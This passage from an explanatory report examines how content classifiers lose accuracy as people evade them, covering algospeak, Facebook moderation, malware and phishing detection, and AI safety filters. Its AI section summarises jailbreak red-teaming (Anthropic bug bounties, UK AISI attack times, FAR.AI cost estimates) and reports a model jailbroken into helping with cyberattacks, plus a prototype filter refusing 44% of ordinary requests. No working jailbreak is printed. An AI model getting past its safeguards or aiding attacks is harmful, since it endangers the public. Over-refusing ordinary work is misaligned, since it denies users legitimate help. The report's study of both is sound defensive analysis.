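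The dictionary also contains hardly any altered versions of politically forbidden terms, such as Xi Jinping's name. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects entirely because the possible penalties are too severe. If so, there are no posts on these subjects for a classifier to catch.

### When readers stop understanding

Spammers can't alter an email so far that it stops selling, and Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, apply the same idea to algospeak. They propose that each additional altered word makes a message harder to detect but also harder to understand, so that beyond some point most of the audience no longer follows it. They describe the writer's aim as making the following product as large as possible:

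$$U(d)\,\bigl(1 - D(d)\bigr)$$

Here *d* is the amount of alteration, *U*(*d*) is the share of readers who understand the message, and *D*(*d*) is the probability that the filter detects it. Suppose that with two altered words, 80% of readers understand and the filter catches 70% of the messages. Then *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)) is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. With three altered words, 60% understand and the filter catches 45%, which gives 33%. With four, 30% understand and the filter catches 20%, which gives 24%, so the writer does best with three.

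To test the idea, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 short English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. GPT-4o picked the six words in each that most strongly marked it as misinformation. A researcher then altered the words step by step, starting with the most important, until about half the sentence had changed. Applying seven methods, including misspellings, emoji, paraphrases and code words, at five levels of alteration to each sentence produced 700 items.

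Seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, served as both the filter and the reader. As the filter, each model classified items as misinformation or not. The reader's task was to restore the original words, and an attempt succeeded if the result was more than 95% similar to the original. Fillies and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate where the curve crossed 50%. The table gives the median across the seven models.

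| Method | Altered words before half the items escape detection | Altered words before models fail to restore half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviation | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Misspelling that gives another known word | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Sound-alike spelling | more than 5 | 4.6 |
| Misspelling that gives no known word | more than 5 | no reliable estimate |

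Neither code words nor sound-alike spellings helped the writer much. A single code word stopped most models from restoring the sentence, but it took two or three to get half the items past detection. (The paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 as the detection figure for GPT-4o-mini, but the median is the same either way.) Sound-alike spellings such as "Kovit" for Covid mostly stayed readable, but the models also kept detecting them.

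Misspellings that turn one known word into another, such as "corn" for "porn", fit the proposal less well. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted curves imply that with five of these in a sentence, about 75% of the items would escape and the model could restore about 46%. Multiplying the two gives about 35%, and this figure was still rising at the highest level of alteration tested. For code words, the same calculation never gives more than about 3%. So a writer who picks the right method may be able to alter a sentence quite a lot before readers give up, at least with this model.

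These numbers are weak evidence about human readers, because none took part. Restoring the original words is also a stricter test than understanding the message. Someone who reads that "the jab" is dangerous gets the message without knowing that an earlier version said "vaccine", so the test probably exaggerates how quickly readers stop understanding paraphrases and code words. The detectors were general-purpose models following a prompt, and a platform's own filter could do better or worse.

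The test also presented each code word without introduction, while real algospeak relies on convention. "Unalive" presumably puzzled people at first, but most people on TikTok now understand it. Fillies and colleagues allow for this by saying that the limit depends on what writers and readers already share. But when millions of viewers have learnt a word, the operator can easily learn it too and add it to its training data. Writers who want a large audience are therefore in a worse position than a small group with a private vocabulary. Dealers who need to reach only their regular customers, for example, can change their terms every month.

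### What deletion did to Facebook commenters

The studies of altered wording look at people who changed their spelling, so they miss anyone who stopped breaking the rules. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) looked for such people among 412 million Facebook comments posted by 1.3 million adult users in the United States between June and August 2022. One of the three researchers worked at Meta.

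Facebook used a classifier to score each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one cut-off, and people could then see them only if they changed their settings to show all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned their authors.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off. Comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from other users. If the cut-off is 0.90, a comment that scores 0.899 is much like one that scores 0.901, but Facebook is far more likely to delete the second. A sudden difference at the cut-off in how commenters behave afterwards is therefore probably an effect of the deletion.

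The jump in deletions isn't from 0 to 100%, since a user's report can bring down a comment below the cut-off and another system can spare one above it. The researchers allow for this with a division:

$$\text{effect of deletion} = \frac{\text{jump in later behaviour at the cut-off}}{\text{jump in the chance of deletion at the cut-off}}$$

Suppose the chance of deletion rises from 20% just below the cut-off to 70% just above it, and the average number of later violations falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The fall of 0.05 comes from only half of the authors, so the effect of a deletion is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

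The method depends on users being unable to control their comments' scores precisely. If skilled abusers aimed just under the cut-off, they would all be in one of the two groups, as the Colombian officials' favoured families were, and the comparison would be unfair. This is unlikely because Facebook users don't see the scores.

The table shows the main results. "Interventions" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The first two rows cover the following week for people with no recent violation, and the last two cover threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time of the deletion.

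| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Change caused by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions against the author | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Comments and posts by the author | 13 | −4.6 |
| Interventions in the thread | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Comments in the thread | 27.7 | −13.2 |

Deleting a comment roughly halved the number of later interventions against the commenter. Part of this drop came from people staying away, since they also wrote about a third less that week. Over 28 days, however, the fall in commenting shrank to 2.0 comments and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the fall in interventions was 0.19 and still significant. People seem to have come back and broken the rules less, but the 28-day estimate for commenting has a wide margin of error, so some of them may have continued to comment less.

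People who had broken the rules once before also received a one-day suspension. Deletion reduced their later interventions too, by 0.28 over 28 days, but this group was smaller and the 21-day estimate wasn't significant. Deletion had no detectable effect in threads that already had more than 20 comments.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the results as greater adherence to the guidelines. But the study counted only comments that Facebook caught. Someone who learnt to word a threat so that the classifier missed it would produce the same fall in that count as someone who stopped making threats (see the table at the start of this section).

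Compliance is the more likely explanation for two reasons. First, an author learns very little from a single deletion about where the boundary lies, and an occasional commenter has much less reason to investigate than a professional spammer. Second, interventions also fell against the other participants in the short threads, by 0.88 per thread. This is even better evidence, because those participants received no warning and Facebook left no sign that a comment had disappeared, so they had nothing to learn from. They wrote about seven fewer comments as well, so the simplest explanation is that a quarrel didn't start. Some of the authors who received a warning may still have evaded moderation. Reviewers could settle the matter by checking a sample of those authors' later comments that stayed up.

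Hiding a comment had almost no effect. For authors with no recent violation, interventions in the following week changed by 0.007, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.011 to a rise of 0.026. This comparison included more than 700,000 authors, enough to detect an effect anywhere near as large as that of deletion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that they could measure the effect of hiding only at the cut-off score where Facebook applied it, and that hiding might have more effect at a higher score.

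A simpler reason may be that deletion came with a warning, while people whose comments Facebook hid may never have noticed and so couldn't respond. If that is right, hiding gives an evader nothing to learn from, but it also gives an ordinary user no reason to behave better. The figures for deletion may also be too low, because Facebook generally hid comments just below the deletion cut-off, so the study compared deletion with hiding rather than with leaving the comment alone.

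### Material close to the line

Facebook keeps borderline comments online but out of sight, following a policy Mark Zuckerberg set out in November 2018. He wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line, people on average engage more with content as it gets closer to being prohibited, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. He proposed showing content to fewer people the closer it came to the line, so that authors would no longer gain by approaching it.

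If Zuckerberg is right about engagement, an author who wants attention has an incentive to write something close to the line. But his claim was about how audiences respond. Insults and shocking pictures attract attention and tend to come close to breaking a rule, so an author who knew nothing about Facebook's rules and repeated whatever got the most comments could end up just short of the line without aiming for it. That line is also set by the written policy, which isn't the same as the score at which a classifier acts. Zuckerberg illustrated the pattern with a smooth curve and gave no numbers, so outsiders can't check whether posts cluster at any point along it.

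In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing internal Meta documents, that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud, and that it charged higher advertising rates to those it suspected with less certainty. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of such content so far that year.

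A cut-off of 95% lets many fraudsters through even if none of them adapts. If Meta's estimates were accurate, 90 out of every 100 advertisers with a score of 90% would be fraudulent, and all 100 would keep their accounts. The fraud that Reuters described could therefore result from the level of the cut-off alone. The fall in user reports doesn't show whether fraudsters adapted either, because it could reflect better detection, less fraud or scams that people find harder to recognise.

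Neither Zuckerberg's statement nor Reuters' report shows that authors or advertisers aimed at a cut-off. Advertisers didn't know the number before the leak, and afterwards they still couldn't see their own scores. Meta could check its own records for signs of aiming. If advertisers had learnt to stay just under 95%, their scores would cluster there, and if Meta lowered the cut-off to 90%, the cluster would move to just under 90%. Fraudsters who ignored the cut-off would keep the same scores, and Meta would ban more of them.

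## What it costs to get past the safety filters on AI models

AI companies use classifiers to stop their models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Some pay people to attack the classifiers, then publish how long the attacks took. The evidence from theses and social media mostly shows that people try to get past classifiers, while the companies' tests give a better idea of how much time, skill and money a determined person needs to succeed.

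### How the filters work

Developers train an AI model to refuse harmful requests, and some add safety classifiers as a second layer. An input classifier scores the user's request. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a cut-off. The system should answer a question about the properties of a household cleaner but not one about how to acquire a restricted chemical. Setting the cut-off involves the same trade-off as it does with posts.

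A jailbreak is a way past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In the paper's simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, since a trick that works on one request probably works on similar ones, so the true chance would be higher. But the calculation shows why a few leaked answers are less dangerous than a method that works nearly every time.

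The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Whether anyone has ever got past a system therefore doesn't distinguish good protection from bad. One jailbreak took ten minutes to find, and another took more than seven hours. Far more people can spare ten minutes than seven hours, and only some of those with seven hours have the skill to succeed.

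### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that describes permitted and restricted content. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues varied these examples, added harmless text from contractors, and trained the input and output classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples, which should be faster than collecting and labelling real cases.

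The researchers then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had succeeded and let them try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate the testers spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with an uncertainty range of 3,242 to 7,417.

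None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. By a stricter standard requiring similar detail, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all of their reports. Anthropic later wrote in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that its bug bounty on the first version had found one universal jailbreak, but it may have been counting a later round of testing.

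The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Few people would use a chatbot that refused almost half of their requests, so the human test mainly shows that a very strict classifier is hard to get past.

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. They tested it on a prepared set of jailbreak attempts, including kinds that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. Adding the classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86%, when the model had only its own training to protect it, to less than 5%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A version built in the same way for the wider range of weapons had a false positive rate of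 about 1.74%.

The researchers had removed attempts that failed even on a model with no safety training, so the 86% doesn't show that most jailbreak attempts succeed in everyday use. The drop to under 5% is still large, but the attempts were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them after a failure. Human testers could adapt theirs, but only against the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 2025 paper therefore doesn't show how long a determined person would need to break the version that was practical for Anthropic to run.

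In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, most of the protection came from the classifiers rather than the model's own training. They ran a sample of the testers' queries against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

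### What the next version changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers and compared it with three newer designs. The testers now had eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it got answers to all eight.

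| System | Serious jailbreaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 19 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Judges each answer together with the request | 9 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 9 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Production version | 5 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The largest improvement is in how much computing the filters need. In the production version, the first check uses the model's own internal activity, which takes almost no extra computing, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. If the previous generation increased computing by 23.7%, as Sharma and colleagues reported, the production version would increase it by less than 1%.

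The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% in the previous generation to 0.05%, when both are measured in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger, but those two figures come from different classifiers and samples. The production version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

Robustness seems to have improved too. The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the testers who found them. The only universal jailbreak against the next design took 100 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The only serious jailbreak found against that version took 30 hours.

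But these counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. The classifiers also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests. Outside experts did find universal jailbreaks for the design whose first check uses less compute, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An empty column in the table therefore doesn't mean no universal jailbreak exists.

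The first prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, and testers later found four universal jailbreaks in its successor. But the successor refused less than 0.1% of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, so it would have been easier to get past even for people who had learnt nothing about the classifiers. The jailbreaks therefore don't establish that attackers wore the classifiers down by gradually learning how they work, although the attackers probably did learn something.

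A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, much as humanisers add errors to essays. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. However, AISI found that the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. The loss evidently varies a great deal between jailbreaks, so defenders can't count on it.

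### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's best-known figures come from testing how well two AI systems, released six months apart, were protected against requests for help with biological weapons. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the later one, AISI's team needed more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak. This is about 40 times as much work, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

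AISI compared only two leading systems, which it doesn't name and presumably chose because they illustrate progress, so the result shouldn't be read as a trend of 40-fold growth every six months. According to the same report, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems. Protection was also much weaker outside biology and for open-weight models. People who download an open-weight model can run it themselves and switch off any classifier that comes with it, and the developer can't fix their copies.

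In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team, which simulates attackers, gave similar ranges. The team took about 30 minutes to break the latest models from some providers and about five hours to break others, while less protected kinds of request took about ten minutes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team more recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Strong protection may be spreading from biology to hacking, but a single newspaper figure, with no account of how the team measured it, is weak evidence.

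These results count against the simplest idea of wear, that people's attempts steadily weaken classifiers. AISI's experts had been attacking AI systems since 2023, yet the best-protected systems took them longer to get past, when practice alone should have made them faster. AISI attributes the difference mostly to how much developers invest in their defences. More capable models were hardly any more robust, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

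However, the comparison is between systems that developers had rebuilt, so it provides little evidence about whether a frozen classifier wears down. Testing that would require timing how long experts take to get past a classifier at release and again a year later, with no changes in between, which none of these tests did.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that needs only yes-or-no feedback and replaces much of the expert's time with a large number of queries. Once such a tool exists, the relevant measures are the computing and access an attack needs and the risk of getting caught.

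### A price for each of four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

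Timm and colleagues first tried every candidate jailbreak on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Candidates that worked on at least half of the requests in a field went on to a larger set. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

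| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of those found were closely related, so Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tests candidates one by one, drops the unpromising ones early and stops at the first success. Outside biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 per field on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the attacker tested every candidate in full instead, the cost would be $719 to $954 on Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The ranking of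 the models stays the same however the attacker works.

The figure of more than $14,000 is a lower bound that depends partly on the size of FAR.AI's experiment. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would. An attacker would then have to try at least 330 or so, on average, to find one that works. Testing more candidates without success would have raised the figure.

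It also applies only to this kind of search, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly adjusts an attack in response to the model's behaviour. Those methods are often more powerful and come closest to real optimisation pressure. A jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol soon showed why the omission matters. In August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, reported that a universal jailbreak had got the model to help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak doesn't have to be universal to have serious consequences. The article also mentions an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that worked only on a narrow range of hacking requests but led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch.

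The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, including the two weak ones. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field.

The biology result may be too favourable. An automated grader classified each attempt as a success or failure, and people who checked a sample found that it had missed a third of the successful biology attempts. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't have been spread so evenly, because Timm and colleagues found ten expert-built jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. But the grader's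 misses could easily have kept some jailbreaks that worked most of the time below 75%. Across all fields, the grader missed 24% of successes and wrongly counted only 2% of failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

Timm and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they didn't check whether the models' answers were correct. They present the dollar figures as a way to compare models, and the evidence for that comparison is strong because the gap between the two pairs of models is far too large for any of these problems to explain.

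### Paid testers and everyone else

Most people who use a chatbot never try to get past its classifiers, and those who do rarely have the skills of AISI's staff. They also know less about the system than Anthropic's testers, who knew its design. On a live service, the company may notice a series of blocked requests and close the account. An ordinary user trying to get past the classifiers would therefore probably need much longer than the published times.

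Other differences, though, suggest that the test may have understated what users could find. A popular chatbot has millions of users, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak that the 183 testers missed. Anthropic's testers could also be paid once an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

An attacker who gives up on Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, so the danger to the public depends largely on the least protected model that is capable enough to help. Attackers who switch no longer make the first model's classifier less accurate, just as Facebook users who leave after a deletion no longer make Facebook's less accurate.

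Safeguards that make attacks harder can also inconvenience harmless users. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that this can affect harmless users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the blocked requests were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra protection came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter cut-off. Attackers can also cause false positives on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made imperceptible changes to harmless images that caused safety classifiers to reject them in up to 84% of cases, although the method assumes full access to the classifier.

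The published times also leave out sharing. A universal jailbreak may take 100 hours to find, but other people can copy it in minutes. If 1,000 people use it, the search works out to six minutes per person. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and retests, and that it used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. A jailbreak that OpenAI blocks within a day will reach far fewer people than one that works for months, even if both took 100 hours to find.

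## How quickly classifiers lose accuracy and how quickly they are updated

The effect of users' efforts on a maintained classifier depends on how quickly the classifier loses accuracy and how quickly its operator restores that accuracy. Researchers have measured one of these rates or the other for classifiers of malware, phishing and AI-written text, but seldom both for the same classifier.

### Measuring a decline

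Researchers measure how fast a frozen classifier loses accuracy by training it on material from before a certain date and testing it on each later period. If the classifier makes more mistakes while the written rule stays the same, the inputs must have changed.

This test can't separate adaptation from natural drift. To do that, researchers also need similar material from people who had no reason to respond to the classifier. Suppose a filter catches 95% of commercial spam at release and 75% two years later, while its catch rate for chain letters falls from 95% to 83%. People who forward chain letters mostly aren't trying to get past a filter, so those 12 points are probably drift. If commercial spam drifted just as much, adaptation accounts for the other 8 points of its 20-point drop. The assumption of equal drift is the weak part of this reasoning, because no comparison group is exactly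 like the spam.

### Twelve years of Android malware

Malware researchers have the longest series, but for years they tested their classifiers in a way that hid the decline. They usually reported an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware that the classifier catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Published scores for Android malware classifiers reached 0.99 out of 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *TESSERACT* that many researchers had mixed apps from all years before splitting them into training and test sets. A model could then learn from a 2016 app to recognise related apps from 2014, but a deployed detector can't learn from apps that don't exist yet.

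They proposed that every training app should be older than every test app, and that about 10% of the test apps should be malware, which they estimated was the realistic share for Android. The malware and harmless apps in each test should also come from the same months. Otherwise a model may learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of detecting malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues trained classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Two well-known classifiers that scored 0.91 and 0.83 on shuffled apps averaged 0.58 and 0.32 over the 24 months. A neural network averaged 0.64, although one of the other two scored higher in the first few months. The best classifier at release may therefore not be the best over two years without updates.

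In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the series to 2025 with about a million apps. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held back the last month of each year to measure initial accuracy. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a common method that combines many small decision trees.

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
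| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

(The paper's text gives 1.47% instead of 1.7% for the malware missed at the start.)

Most of the loss came within three years. F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Some of this movement may be due to how little malware Haque and colleagues found for 2017 and for 2023 onwards, because F1 tends to be lower when malware makes up a smaller share of the apps. For example, a classifier that misses half the malware and flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.66 if half the apps are malware, but 0.53 if only 5% are. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this mix, so its rise to 64% is better evidence of decline than the fall in F1.

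The measured decline also depends on the starting date. On an older collection of apps, the score of a LightGBM model trained on apps from 2012 fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014, then stayed at about 0.68 through 2018. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that a single split between training and test periods can give a lucky result, and recommends repeating the test from a series of starting dates.

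Some of the decline is surely due to evasion. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for example, scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. But malware authors were presumably trying to get past commercial antivirus products and app store checks. They weren't responding to Haque and colleagues' classifiers, which nobody had deployed.

Developers of harmless apps have little reason to hide from a malware detector, so changes in their apps offer a rough comparison for changes in malware. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the features of harmless apps and malware had moved since 2013. Harmless apps had moved further, especially in how their functions call one another, probably because Android and programmers' habits had changed. A large change in malware's features is therefore weak evidence of evasion by itself.

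The comparison still doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to drift. Harmless apps can change a great deal without starting to look like malware, and LightGBM flagged fewer of them over time. Later measurements from Haque and colleagues' research group are hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion that false positives stayed low because harmless apps behave more consistently.

The labels also miss some evasion. Both studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none does. The most successful malware, which evades every engine, is therefore labelled harmless and never counted as a missed case. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the engines' verdicts take about a year to stabilise, so an operator who waits for settled labels would be retraining on malware that is about a year old.

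### What retraining recovers for malware

Kamol and colleagues compared frozen classifiers with ones they retrained every month, using correct labels for up to 400 newly selected apps. The table shows F1 scores for classifiers that use an app's code and manifest without running the app.

| Classifier | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, frozen after 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
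| Chen and colleagues' method, updated monthly | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| CADE, updated with the same number of labels | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The frozen classifier and the updated ones use different methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to retraining. But a rise from 0.36 to 0.71 is large, and 400 labels a month is few compared with the roughly 1.8 million samples that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal processes each day. CADE's result is just as informative, because it ended below the frozen classifier despite being updated. Even the better updating method lost a quarter of its starting score. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also reports that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

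### Phishing attacks that last hours

A phishing message, which tricks people into giving away passwords, can do its damage within a few hours. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook dealt with such attacks when it was checking 25 billion user actions a day.

They divide the contest into four phases. In the first, an attack runs unnoticed until Facebook detects it. In the second, Facebook builds a response. In the third, the response is working but the attacker hasn't noticed. In the fourth, the attacker looks for a way round it. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two. For instance, it may let a suspected phisher continue to see their own messages while hiding them from everyone else, so that the phisher doesn't realise anything has changed.

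In one case, Facebook filtered phishing messages that had predictable subject lines. The phishers then added punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using spam reports and the senders' network addresses, and the phishers had to switch to networks of hijacked computers. Facebook preferred to rely on features like network addresses because they are harder for attackers to change than words.

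As an illustration, Stein and colleagues plot one phishing attack, which Facebook detected in its eighth hour. Facebook could update some of the information its classifiers used much faster. Simple counts, such as how often people had posted a link in the past hour, took 10 to 15 milliseconds to update. More complex features took 5 to 10 seconds, and those that drew on all of the previous day's activity took up to a day. These updates didn't teach the classifiers to recognize new tactics, but a classifier that already treats a sudden burst of identical links as suspicious can catch a new link without retraining.

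Stein and colleagues would accept a less accurate classifier in order to respond faster. They prefer a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, responding today results in 20 false positives instead of 1,000. The attack also reaches far fewer people.

Newer figures suggest that many attacks end sooner. *Google Discovers 9,500 New Malicious Sites Every Day* (eWeek, 2012) reported that some phishers stayed online for less than an hour to avoid detection. By 2024, Google had found that the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes, according to Shteriova in *Google Chrome Adds Real-Time Safe Browsing Protection*. These figures don't establish a trend, because the first describes some phishing sites and the second is an average over all malicious sites.

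*Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) announced that Google's Chrome browser would check sites in real time. Until then, Chrome's standard setting had checked sites against a list on the user's device that updated every 30 to 60 minutes. An average malicious site could appear and disappear between two updates, even if Google recognised it at once. Real-time checks could therefore make Google's classifier more useful without making it more accurate.

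Other studies report much longer times because they measure from a different starting point. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between the registration of a phishing domain and its detection, and 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service. An attacker may leave a new domain unused for two weeks, so these times don't show how long people were exposed. For legitimate domains that attackers had taken over, the median was 86 days, and some of that time must have passed before the takeover.

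*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) followed the addresses from which phishers sent email through one British hosting company. In January 2021 these addresses sent phishing emails for 41.5 hours on average, but many of the busiest continued for weeks. Blocking known addresses would have been useful against those but much less so against addresses that phishers dropped within a day.

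Operators can respond well once someone reports a page they missed. *PhishLang* (2024) reported undetected phishing pages to the operators and monitored the pages for up to a week. Google Safe Browsing's detection of pages that used one kind of evasion rose from 35% to 73%, and Microsoft SmartScreen's detection of pages that used another kind rose from 18% to 86%. The study had no comparison group of unreported pages, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

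Official confirmation can take longer. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes an automated system that produced blocking rules a median of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, before experts at Japan's computer emergency response centre verified the phishing sites. The system's developers ran this evaluation themselves, and browsers may have blocked some of the sites before the experts verified them.

Even a quick response comes too late for people the attack reached before anyone noticed it. *Tracking What Works* (2026) studied campaigns that spread infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data. On average, 43.5% of the observed infections in campaigns involving software came after the researchers discovered the campaign, as did 29.9% in campaigns involving games. Stopping every campaign when it was discovered would have prevented less than half of the infections. A phishing or malware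 filter could have the same average accuracy every month and still miss the first few hours of every new attack. A test on yearly data wouldn't reveal this gap.

### AI-writing detectors and three kinds of change

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) comes closest to separating adaptation from drift. It uses abstracts of scientific papers to test what happens to AI-writing detectors when people deliberately evade them, when companies release new language models, and when human writing changes.

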